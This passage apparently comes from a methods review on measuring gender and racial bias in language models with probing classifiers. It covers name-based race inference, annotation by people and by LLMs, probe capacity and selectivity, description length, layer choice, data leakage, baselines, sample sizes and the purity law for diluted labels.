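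Leaving the group out doesn't solve the problem, because Black people still appear in the text. The list for White people includes "Williams" and "Johnson". In the census figures reproduced in *What are the 5,000 Most Common Last Names in the U.S.?*, 47.7% of people named Williams are Black and 45.8% are White, and 34.6% of people named Johnson are Black. The automatic rule would count a Black nurse named Williams as White. Some surnames are more distinctive. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017) reports that more than 87% of people named Washington are Black, but in running text "Washington" is more often a city or a president.

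A human annotator who labels people by their names faces the same uncertainty. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested ways of inferring race from names on 17,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Tools that used only the surname were right 63.5% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model that saw the full name, labelled only half of the voters and was right for 89.3% of those. A tool trained on voter records was right for 94.1% of the half it was most confident about.

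The half of the voters that Claude Haiku labelled "Unknown" included a disproportionate number of older Black voters. Partly for this reason, its labels overstated the age gap between White and Black voters by 6.0 years, when the true gap was 4.3. A "none" label can bias a probe's training set in a similar way. If annotators use it whenever a name is ambiguous, the remaining contexts will over-represent people whose names are easy to classify.

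Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, describe a dilemma with ambiguous names. Assigning such a name to its most likely group causes systematic errors, but excluding it changes who is in the sample. They also distinguish a person's identity from how others perceive it, and suggest that some names are better evidence of perception than of identity. This distinction partly justifies using names to measure bias, because a reader may associate "Nurse Garcia" with Hispanic people whatever the nurse's own identity. But perceptions vary between readers. For example, Andrea is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany, so guidelines that allow names should specify whose naming customs apply.

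### Combined groups and gendered languages

Measuring gender and race separately can miss associations with combined groups, such as Asian women. Suppose 100 contexts for "nurse" describe 50 White women and 50 Asian men. The gender and race scores are both 0, as they would be with 25 people in each of the four combinations. The difference is visible only if the annotators label the combinations. In *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, a study of static embeddings, White men were associated with 59% of the traits tested and Black women with 5%.

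Combined labels need more evidence, because a context must indicate both gender and race. Labels based on names are also less accurate for some combinations. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, used names and home addresses to predict the race of voters in six US states. The predictions were correct for 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women, and for 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. Much of the difference came from women who had taken the surname of a partner of another race. Among women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared it, using the earlier surname raised accuracy from 13.5% to 40.1% for Asian women and from 10.9% to 50.6% for Hispanic women.

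In languages that mark gender grammatically, the target word itself usually reveals the gender, so a probe could succeed by recognising the word's form. A French nurse, for example, is an "infirmier" or an "infirmière". Ngo and colleagues replaced such words with double forms, such as "infirmier/infirmière", and three French annotators agreed on the form for each occupation. Double forms suit a list of facts about a patient, but they would make ordinary sentences unnatural and might change the model's vectors.

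Grammatical gender also doesn't always match a person's gender. The French word "victime" (victim) is feminine even when the victim is a man, and the pronoun "elle" can refer to a table. In German, "sie" can mean "she" or "they", and "Sie" means "you". Word lists translated from English would mislabel many contexts in these languages that the original lists would label correctly in English.

### Using existing annotations

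Researchers can avoid new annotation if a corpus already has suitable labels. Zhao and colleagues used a version of Wikipedia in which more than 17 million word occurrences had one of 34 labels for the kind of thing the word refers to. "Apple", for example, is labeled "organization" where it means the company. To reduce computation, they used at most 100 contexts for each combination of word and label, which also kept common words from dominating. "France" as a location alone had 98,582 contexts. The training set still had about 2.2 million contexts, far more than a project could annotate by hand.

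These labels record what a word refers to, whether or not the passage makes it clear. One context mentions only that an actor had been in "Goodfellas". The correct label is "art", because "Goodfellas" is a film, but Zhao and colleagues found that the sentence contained too little information for the probe to predict this. A gender label taken from a database of famous people would have the same weakness. It would label a nurse as a woman because the real person was one, even if the passage never indicates her gender.

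### Language models as annotators

Language models can now label far more text than human annotators can, but they may apply stereotypes when they do. In *ProText* (2026), a test of how models gender people in long texts, the models added pronouns where the source text had none, using "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. Ngo and colleagues gave nine language models the same task as their human participants, and both groups associated some of the same occupations with one gender, such as manual workers with men and homemakers with women.

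Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, collected about 4 million judgements from 19 models available in early 2026. He changed only the name in a short biography or the dialect of a message. All 19 models were less likely to call a text professional when it was in African American Vernacular English instead of Standard American English, and the average drop was 77 percentage points. Changing the name had much smaller effects. Eighteen models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the average difference was 1.2 percentage points and was statistically significant in only one model. Törnberg asked about people's traits, not their group, so his results don't give an error rate for a probe's labels. They show that models use hints about identity without being asked to.

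Even a modest tendency of this kind can change a bias score. In an earlier example, people labelled 1,000 contexts for "nurse" as 350 women, 300 men and 350 "none", which gives a score of 50/650 = 0.077. Suppose a language model's labels match theirs, except that it assigns 70 of the "none" contexts to women. The score more than doubles, to 120/720 = 0.167, even though 93% of the labels match. A check of 50 contexts would find only about three or four disagreements, which a researcher could easily dismiss as noise. Törnberg warns that comparing a model's labels with a small human sample is unlikely to reveal such patterns.

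The probe would then learn the annotating model's stereotypes, and researchers would mistakenly attribute them to the model under study. One safeguard, for both human and model annotators, is to hide the target word. An annotator who sees "The ____ finished her shift at dawn" can't rely on assumptions about nurses. Stereotypes about the rest of the passage, such as the lullaby, could still affect the labels, so researchers would need to check a large sample of the contexts that contain no explicit sign.

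## How powerful should the probe be, and which vectors should it read?

Bommasani and Liang use a linear probe, but researchers can train any classifier on a model's vectors. The usual alternative is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that combines the vector's entries into intermediate values, called hidden units, and uses those to score the labels. An MLP can learn rules that no linear classifier can, such as "predict 'women' if exactly one of these two entries is large".

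Researchers disagree about whether a more powerful probe is better. A powerful probe may learn the task from its training labels, so that its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. A weak probe may miss information that the vectors contain. The choice affects the bias score because two probes trained on the same labelled contexts can assign different numbers of new contexts to each group.

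### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much a probe can learn on its own. Their main example was predicting parts of speech, with 45 possible labels. For each real task they built a control task, which has the same sentences and the same set of labels but assigns the labels at random. Every distinct word gets one random label and keeps it in all sentences, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define

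selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

These probes read vectors from ELMo's first contextual layer and were trained on almost 40,000 sentences. The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 percentage points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the random one, so its small advantage on the real task may come from its greater capacity to memorise. But the linear probe got 71.2% of the random labels right, so a simple probe can memorise a good deal too.

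The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The MLP often labelled singular names that end in "s", such as "Dataproducts", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate cues for names and plurals into a distinction that the model did not represent. A powerful group probe could likewise combine signs of a hospital setting and a junior post into the label "women", even if the model doesn't associate those signs with women.

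On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the MLP was more accurate than the simplest probe (92.3% against 89.0%) but less selective (−0.7 against 6.6). Hewitt and Liang concluded that the simplest probe could not extract some of the information about sentence structure.

### A control task for nurses

This method doesn't work for a probe with a single target. When the target is "nurse", every context contains "nurse" or "nurses", so the probe would have at most two random labels to memorise in the control task, one for each word. Almost any probe would reach close to 100% accuracy on that task, and selectivity would be zero or negative.

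Giving each context its own random label doesn't measure the probe's capacity. The training labels would be unrelated to the test labels, so any probe would perform at chance level on the test set, however much it could memorise. This check can still expose errors, such as the same passage appearing in both sets.

A useful control assigns random labels according to something that recurs across contexts and that the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with position in a model's written reasoning. Its probes read a vector from the reasoning and predict whether an intervention with that vector will succeed. Interventions succeed more often at earlier positions. One control gives all vectors at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position. All 50 probes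 in the main analysis did better with real labels than with shuffled ones. The average gain in AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

A probe that covers many professions could use the same design, with professions in place of positions:

| Labels | What the probe can use to predict them |
|---|---|
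| Real | The profession and the group in this context |
| One random group per profession | The profession only |
| Real labels shuffled within each profession | The profession's usual group only |

Suppose accuracy is 80% with the real labels and 70% with the shuffled ones. The probe can then reach 70% just from the fact that nurses are usually women and carpenters usually men, and only the other 10 points show that it can tell a woman nurse from a man nurse. For a probe with a single target word, researchers could base the random labels on the word just before the target, so that "young nurse" always counts as "men" and "the nurse" as "women". A probe that learns these labels easily could also learn accidental links between neighbouring words and groups in a small training set.

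*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control tasks, which use random labels, don't isolate what the probe learns by itself, because the vectors can help it with the random task too. The paper's own probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests indicated the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the probe has learned the task by itself.

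### The argument for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which is how much the vector R reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

H(Y) is the entropy of the labels, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the vector. We can't compute H(Y | R) directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy loss is never below it, because the loss equals H(Y | R) plus a nonnegative penalty for the difference between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. Subtracting the loss from H(Y) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

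Suppose people label 40% of the contexts for "nurse" as women, 25% as men and 35% as "none". The labels then have an entropy of 1.56 bits. If a linear probe has a loss of 0.90 bits on new contexts, the vectors contain at least 0.66 bits about the label. If an MLP has a loss of 0.70 bits, they contain at least 0.86. Apart from sampling error, both figures are lower bounds, so the larger one is closer to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe. In their view, a probe learning the task is no different from the vectors containing the information. They also ask why selectivity should penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

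They prove an awkward consequence of their argument, which is that a vector can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does. A model computes its vectors from the sentence, so anyone who has the sentence can compute the vector and make any prediction that the vector allows. If every vector is also unique to one position in one sentence, one could in principle recover the sentence from the vector, and the two contain exactly the same amount of information about the label. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) supports this uniqueness assumption for models that read from left to right, like GPT-2. In GPT-2, though, the vector for "nurse" corresponds only to the text up to that word.

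A perfect probe on BERT's vectors would recover everything that readers can see in the passage and reproduce their labels. Its counts would match the human counts, so the score would describe the text instead of the model. Any gap between the text's associations and the model's, which Bommasani and Liang want to measure, would disappear. Researchers can learn about the model from the score only if the probe has limits, and the score then also depends on those limits. They therefore shouldn't choose a probe for a bias measure by its accuracy alone.

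In practice, no probe extracts all the information in a vector. Pimentel and colleagues trained MLPs to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from the vectors of a multilingual BERT and from fastText, a static embedding. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less information than the static ones, yet the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five languages, because the probes had too little training data to extract everything. They recommend that future work define "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

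### Information that a linear probe can use

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use an encrypted document to illustrate the difference between having information and being able to use it. The encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, but extracting it without the key would take an enormous amount of work. They therefore replace H(Y | R) in the formula with the lowest loss that any probe of a chosen kind could achieve. If that kind is linear, information counts only when a linear rule can extract it.

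This gives a precise meaning to Bommasani and Liang's choice of linear classifiers, which they use to prioritise associations that are easy to decode. The choice suits their concern with systems that other developers build on a model's vectors, because even a simple component can pick up such associations. Pimentel and colleagues also acknowledge this advantage of simple probes. However, a weak result from a linear probe can't rule out an association stored in a more complicated form.

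### Measuring effort with description length

Accuracy measures how well a probe performs after training but not how hard the task was to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both together by treating the labels as a message. Suppose Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. For example, a label takes about 0.6 bits if p is 0.66 and about 3.3 bits if p is 0.10.

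In their "online" method, Alice sends a first block of labels without a probe. With K possible labels, each one costs log₂ K bits. She and Bob then train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use them to encode the next block, and they repeat this until Bob has all the labels. The total is

length = t₁ log₂ K − (sum of log₂ p(yᵢ | rᵢ) over all contexts after the first block)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block, yᵢ and rᵢ are the label and vector for context i, and p comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. The invented example below compares two models on 400 labelled contexts for "nurse". With three possible labels, each label in the first block takes log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits.

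| Contexts | Labels used in training | Model A, bits per label | Model A, total | Model B, bits per label | Model B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 0 | 1.585 | 79 | 1.585 | 79 |
| 51–100 | 50 | 1.2 | 60 | 1.6 | 80 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 1.4 | 140 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.6 | 120 | 0.6 | 120 |
| All | | | 349 | | 419 |

Both probes perform equally well on the last block, so comparing only their final performance would show no difference. Model A has a shorter description length because the probe needs fewer examples to learn from its vectors. Sending all 400 labels without a probe would take 634 bits, so the compression is 634/349 = 1.82 for model A and 634/419 = 1.51 for model B.

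Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with this method. On ELMo's bottom layer, where a word's vector doesn't depend on its context, an MLP predicted 93.7% of the real labels and 96.3% of the random ones. Accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode the random labels better, but describing the real labels took about 173,000 bits, compared with 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, while description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten. A second method, which also counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results.

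Compression can be misleading when one group label is much more common than the others. If 90% of contexts are labeled "none" and 5% belong to each gender, a probe that doesn't use the vectors at all needs only 0.57 bits per label, which is already a compression of 2.8 relative to a uniform code. A code based on the label frequencies is a fairer baseline. Definitions of compression also vary. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) divides the probe's code length by the length without a probe, so a lower value means more compression in that paper.

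Description length shows how easily a probe can recover the labels "women", "men" and "none", but not which group the model associates with nurses, so it can't replace the bias score. It is useful alongside the score as a check on whether the probe found a clear pattern.

### Conditional probing

A probe may also succeed because of information that is available without the contextual model. If it covers several professions, for example, the word "nurse" is itself a clue to the label. Researchers often subtract the performance of a probe trained on a baseline, such as the word's static embedding. But this can hide what the contextual vector adds. Hewitt and colleagues instead give the second probe both sources together:

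conditional performance = performance with [B; R] − performance with [B; 0]

B is the baseline vector, R is the contextual vector, the semicolon concatenates them, and 0 is a vector of zeros. Suppose a probe is right 70% of the time with the static embedding, 68% with the contextual vector and 85% with both. Subtracting the static score from the contextual score gives −2 points, as if the contextual vector added nothing, while the conditional method gives a gain of 15 points.

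The method can change conclusions about what each layer encodes. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, information about parts of speech seems to fade in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the part already available in the word's context-free embedding fades, while the part that comes from context persists.

For social associations, however, the baseline may remove what the researchers want to measure. If a model associates the word "nurse" with women regardless of the sentence, the static embedding may contain that association too, and conditional probing won't count it toward the contextual vector. Conditional probing is better suited to checking whether a probe uses the passage at all. It adds little when there is only one target, because the baseline vector is the same in nearly every context.

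### Evidence from newer models

Much of this debate concerned ELMo and BERT, but recent work on larger models reaches similar conclusions. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) tested linear probes and MLPs on 25 models with up to 8 billion parameters in six languages. For grammatical features such as tense and number, accuracy in English stayed near 0.9–1.0 throughout the models, and selectivity was 0.4–0.6. When the probes predicted a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", selectivity was close to zero even where accuracy was high. Linear probes were more selective than MLPs on average in both tasks.

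*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) has evidence both for and against using MLPs as probes. It trained them to extract answers from six models' vectors. On a task about the colours of objects, the right answer was among the probe's top ten guesses 82–88% of the time, but the control task reached 88–99%. Without the control, the probe would have seemed to succeed. On other tasks, the MLP extracted answers in 5 of 10 cases where a method that applies the model's own output layer had failed, so some information was in a nonlinear form.

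Nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) but supported the same findings. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) report that nonlinear probes can't make up for a shortage of texts with signs of group membership. A linear probe is therefore a sensible default for a bias score, with a small MLP as a check. The choice of probe matters little for a target if both give similar shares for women and men, but if the shares differ, the score depends on the probe and researchers should report both.

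### Which layer?

A language model computes a vector for each word at every layer, and the probe reads one of them. Bommasani and Liang use the final layer of BERT and GPT-2, which may not be the best choice. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) trained linear probes on ten models to predict 58 properties of words, such as emotional tone and concreteness. Selectivity was never highest in the final layer. In models that read from left to right, the last fifth of the layers contained fewer than 1% of the best results.

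The losses may be modest, since probes on contextual vectors kept 80–90% of their peak selectivity across large parts of the network. But those probes predicted fixed properties of words, while a group label depends on the passage. Zhao and colleagues, whose labels did depend on the passage, found that BERT's performance rose from layer to layer and levelled off near the top. Evidence on gender is sparser. *It's How You Ask* (2026) used probes to predict the gender of the name at the end of a message from vectors averaged over the text. Accuracy peaked at 0.717 in layer 5 and was 0.61–0.68 in most other layers.

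The best layer varies by model and property, so researchers need to test several. They should pick the layer where the probe has the lowest loss on held-out labelled contexts, before they calculate any bias scores. Picking the layer with the largest bias score would exaggerate the bias, because some layers will score higher than others by chance.

### Words in several pieces

When a model splits a word into pieces, most of these studies average the pieces' vectors. Li and Subramani use only the last piece's vector, citing earlier evidence that it holds the meaning of the whole word. The choice matters most in models that process text from left to right. If such a model splits "businesswoman" into "business" and "woman", the vector for "business" can't depend on "woman", so only the second vector can contain the gender, and averaging would dilute it. In BERT, every piece's vector can depend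 on the whole word, so averaging is safer.

Neither rule solves every problem with rare words. Zhao and colleagues describe a passage in which BERT split "glutamate" into four pieces and "neurotransmitters" into six. The phrase "brain development" pointed to the correct class, biology, but they suspect that noise from the short pieces obscured this signal. Unusual professions and surnames may cause similar errors, which comparing a group probe's accuracy on split and unsplit words could help reveal.

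### Regularisation

Regularisation limits how closely a probe can fit its training labels. A common form, weight decay, adds a penalty to the loss:

penalised loss = loss + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

A larger λ makes the weights smaller. Hewitt and Liang found that the right amount of weight decay could make MLPs more selective, but that amount was hard to know in advance. Dropout, which switches off random entries during training, was the most popular method at the time but did not consistently improve selectivity. For their linear probe, limiting the complexity of the weights raised selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

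Strong regularisation can distort a bias score. As the regularisation strength λ grows, the probe's weights shrink towards zero, leaving only the constants, and the probe predicts the most common training label for every context. If that label is "women", the bias score is 1. If it is "none", the score is undefined. Bommasani and Liang don't specify a value for λ, so anyone repeating their method has to choose one. The probe's loss on held-out labelled contexts is again a better guide to this choice than the score, and recomputing the score with a few other values of λ will show how much it depends on the choice.

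### One probe per target, or one for all?

Bommasani and Liang's procedure trains a separate probe for each target word, which lets the probe adapt to how the model represents that word but requires labels for each target. The probe also learns how common each label is. Annotators assigned 87% of the gendered Wikipedia contexts for "nurse" to women, so a probe trained on them learns to favor "women" when the vector doesn't clearly indicate either gender. Some of the resulting score then comes from the training labels rather than the model's vectors.

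A shared probe can use labels from many targets. Zhao and colleagues trained one probe for each class of meaning on 35,399 words in context and tested it on 44,250 other words. But a shared group probe can still learn each profession's usual group from the labels.

A better design would leave the profession under study out of the probe's training data. Researchers could train the probe on carpenters, dancers, pilots and others, then apply it to nurses. If it tended to classify nurses of unstated gender as women, that tendency could not come from labels for nurses, because the training data had none. This design depends on the model representing gender similarly across professions. Researchers can check this by labelling some contexts for "nurse" and comparing the probe's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the training professions.

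## How many labelled contexts are needed, and what does a chance-level result mean?

Choosing a probe, a layer or a regularisation strength requires held-out labelled contexts. Bommasani and Liang don't report how many contexts they labelled to train their probe or how accurate it was on held-out ones. Anyone repeating the method therefore has to decide how many contexts to label, how to divide them, and how to tell a working probe from one that performs at chance.

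### Keeping related contexts together

A random split can cause leakage, which means that near-copies of the same text end up in both the training set and the test set. A Wikipedia article about one nurse may contain the word "nurse" ten times, and the three-sentence passages around those mentions will often overlap. If some of these passages are in each set, the probe can label the test passages correctly by using details specific to that article.

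Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, reports that a linear probe in an earlier version of the paper appeared to be 84.5% accurate at predicting, from a model's vectors, which of two replies a person had preferred. Each pair of replies appeared in the data as two rows, the difference between their vectors and the same difference with its sign reversed. Kirin had split the data by row, so the test set contained sign-reversed copies of training rows. Accuracy was 61.5% after Kirin kept each pair's rows together and corrected an error in the truncation of long texts.

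Leakage can also push accuracy below chance. Another of Kirin's probes classified each reply separately, and 74% of its test replies had their partner in the training set with the opposite label. The probe tended to give a test reply its partner's label, and its accuracy was only 21.75%. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports the same problem with pairs of near-identical examples, where accuracy was 24% when the data were split by row and 56% when they were split by pair. A gender probe could fail the same way on sentence pairs that differ only in "her" and "his". A result far below chance is therefore a sign of a faulty split rather than a reversed bias.

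In some datasets, grouping the split hardly changes the result. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found differences of at most 0.003 in AUC between grouped and ungrouped splits. In Hai and Li's study of bias probes, random splits raised AUC by at most 0.011, because every template occurred equally often with each group and so did not help predict the label. Natural text may not be balanced in this way, and grouping has little downside, so it is still worth doing. Kirin's rule is to check that no unit appears on both sides of the split. For a target-word probe, the unit should be the source article, or the person if several articles describe the same person. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) applies the stricter, person-level standard to questions about scientists, and treats different questions about the same person as leakage if they fall on both sides of the split.

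Identical vectors need a separate check. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that a probe reached an AUC close to 1 in a control experiment where there was nothing to detect. Some short or templated texts had exactly the same averaged vector, and copies had ended up in both the training and test sets. GPT-2 gives "nurse" the same vector in every passage that begins "The nurse", so no probe trained on that vector can tell these passages apart, even if their labels differ.

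### What the probe should beat

The simplest baseline always predicts the most common label. If that label is "women" and covers 40% of the contexts for "nurse", the baseline is right 40% of the time. If it is "none" and covers 90%, the baseline is right 90% of the time. Accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the label frequencies. An AUC calculated only on the contexts labelled "women" or "men" avoids this problem, because guessing gives 0.5 whatever the proportion of each label.

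Another baseline is a probe trained on shuffled labels, which is useful for exposing errors such as leakage but easy to beat. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compares several baselines for a probe that identifies ten emotions:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Classifier using word frequencies only | 54.6 |
| Probe on the model's input embeddings | 54.5 |
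| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6 |

The probe scores 53 points above the shuffled-label baseline but only 9 above a simple word-frequency classifier. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses both baselines because shuffling tests whether the vectors are related to the labels at all, while the classifier measures how well word frequencies alone predict the labels. For "nurse", the word-based baseline could be a rule based on whether the passage contains "she" or "he".

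*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a stricter comparison, with copies of the model whose layers have random weights. In one of its experiments, only the middle layers of the trained model did better than the random copies. A random network can still pass some information from "she" to the vector for "nurse", so this baseline shows how much training contributes.

Researchers who report a probe's best layer should compare it with the best layer under shuffled labels, so that the probe and the baseline go through the same selection. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels had an average AUC of 0.488 over all layers, but one reached 0.622 in the best layer by luck.

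### Seeds, samples and error bars

Researchers often train a probe with several random seeds and report the spread of the results. The spread shows how much the result depends on random choices in splitting the data and training the probe, but not how much it would change with a different sample of contexts.

Cross-validation has a similar weakness. It divides the labelled contexts into, say, five parts called folds, and for each fold it trains a probe on the other four and tests it on that one. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, explain that the usual error bars are too narrow because each context is used for both training and testing, which makes the folds' results correlated. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 datasets, estimates that the error bars are too narrow by a factor of about 1.7.

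The bias score has a sampling error too. In the running example, the probe assigns 400 contexts for "nurse" to women and 250 to men, so the women's share is p = 0.615 and the score is 2p − 1 = 0.231. If the contexts are independent, the standard error of the score is

2 × √(p(1 − p) / 650) = 0.038

and a 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.31. With counts of 40 and 25, the standard error is 0.12 and the interval includes zero. Small counts also push the score upwards, because a distance can't be negative. A word with no lean at all would score about 0.10 on average with 65 predictions.

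These figures account only for error from the choice of new contexts. A different set of labelled contexts would have produced a different probe. To include both sources of error, researchers can use the bootstrap: they draw random samples of the articles with replacement, retrain the probe on each sample, and recalculate the score.

Detecting a small bias takes many labelled examples. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, considered a system that is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. He calculated that establishing this bias with 95% confidence takes 11,903 examples, but the largest suitable dataset had 3,160. His estimate is conservative because it uses a general bound and assumes the largest possible variance. The usual normal approximation would require at most about 1,540 examples, split equally between the two kinds of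 sentence. By either method, a few hundred examples are too few, and a measured bias of zero in such a sample doesn't show that the system is unbiased.

In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) propose running a small pilot study to estimate how much data the full study needs. They aim for a sample with a power of at least 0.8, meaning that a test has at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to show that probes predict verb tense better from BERT than from GloVe, but 4,096 sentences were enough. By their formula, which rests on worst-case guarantees, at least 158,000 training sentences were needed, but about 16,000 proved sufficient.

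A learning curve is a more practical way to decide how many contexts to label. In *From Encoding to Generation*, accuracy was 58.7% with 80 training examples per emotion, 61.6% with 160, 63.2% with 240 and 63.6% with 320. The last 80 examples added only 0.4 points, so labelling more would probably have improved accuracy very little. Researchers can plot the same kind of curve for "nurse" and stop labelling when both the probe's loss and the bias score level off.

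### When few texts mention the group

Many contexts contain no sign of a group, and Hai and Li studied how this affects a probe. They use purity, written α, to mean the share of texts with an explicit sign. They tested six openly available models: BERT, four sizes of GPT-2, and the newer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters. In each model, they compared men with women, White with Black people, Christians with Muslims, and young with elderly people, for a total of 24 pairs of model and contrast.

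Hai and Li built their sentences from 340 combinations of a template and a profession, trait or activity. Each combination gave one sentence per group, such as "The man works as a carpenter", for a total of 680 marked sentences per contrast. They also wrote 680 unmarked sentences with "person" or "individual" in place of the group word, and gave these random group labels. The probe was a linear classifier whose input was the average of all the word vectors in a sentence, taken from a middle layer. They used five-fold cross-validation, kept each combination in a single fold, and repeated the procedure with five seeds.

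When every sentence was marked, AUC was 1.000 for all 24 pairs. With 300 sentences and a purity of 0.3, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73:

| Model | Separation s | AUC, all sentences marked | AUC, 30% marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.4–18.8 | 1.000 | 0.699–0.713 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 14.2–27.8 | 1.000 | 0.702–0.728 |
| GPT-2 Large | 16.4–33.3 | 1.000 | 0.691–0.716 |
| GPT-2 XL | 18.7–39.8 | 1.000 | 0.715–0.729 |
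| BERT | 13.3–25.1 | 1.000 | 0.671–0.720 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.3–18.5 | 1.000 | 0.686–0.722 |

The separation s is the distance between the centres of the two groups' vectors, in standard deviations, along the direction that best separates them. It varies almost fivefold across models, yet every model has a perfect AUC when all sentences are marked, so that AUC doesn't show which models separate the groups more strongly.

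Templates also exaggerated the separation. When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase the sentences, AUC stayed between 0.984 and 1.000 in the three models they tested, but s fell by about half or more, including from 8.3 to 2.8 for gender in Qwen.

### The purity law

Hai and Li derived a formula for the highest AUC a probe can reach at a given purity. Suppose the probe's scores for marked sentences follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on s/2 for women and −s/2 for men. Scores for unmarked sentences follow the same curve centred on 0, whatever their label.

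AUC compares a random sentence labelled "women" with a random one labelled "men". If both are marked, their scores differ by s on average. If only one is marked, they differ by s/2, and if neither is, the order is a coin toss. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √2, so the chance of a correct order is Φ(s/√2) when both are marked and Φ(s/(2√2)) when one is. Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives the purity law:

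highest AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

When the groups are well separated, both Φ terms are almost 1, and the formula simplifies to 0.5 + α(2 − α)/2. At a purity of 0.3 the calculation is:

| Sentences compared | Share of comparisons | Correct order | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both marked | 0.3² = 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |
| One marked | 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Neither marked | 0.7² = 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.245 |
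| Total | | | 0.755 |

Even a model that separates the groups perfectly can't achieve an AUC above 0.755, because almost half the comparisons are between two sentences with random labels. The model matters only when the separation is modest. With a separation of s = 2, for example, the highest AUC is 0.65.

For each pair, Hai and Li measured s once on the marked sentences and used it to predict AUC at nine levels of purity. The median error was 0.015 and the largest was 0.048, for gender in BERT. At a purity of 0.3, the real probes fell 0.03–0.08 short of the maximum, which Hai and Li attribute to the limited training data.

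The close fit confirms the arithmetic of diluting labels more than it tests a theory of language models. Hai and Li assigned the random labels themselves, and all the measured separations were large enough to make the prediction practically the same for every model. They also prove that a linear probe's AUC has a lower ceiling when vectors lie on a curved surface, because the probe can use only straight-line distances. They confirm this on artificial data but treat it as only a rough account of real models.

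### When a null result is informative

A probe that performs at chance may mean that the vectors contain no group information, or that the test was too weak to find it. Hai and Li work out where the boundary lies. If scores and labels are unrelated, the AUC on a test set varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of test sentences in the two groups. With equal groups and n sentences in total, this is close to 1/√(3n), or 0.033 for 300 sentences. A one-sided test at the 5% level calls a result significant if AUC exceeds 0.5 by 1.645 standard deviations, or about 0.055.

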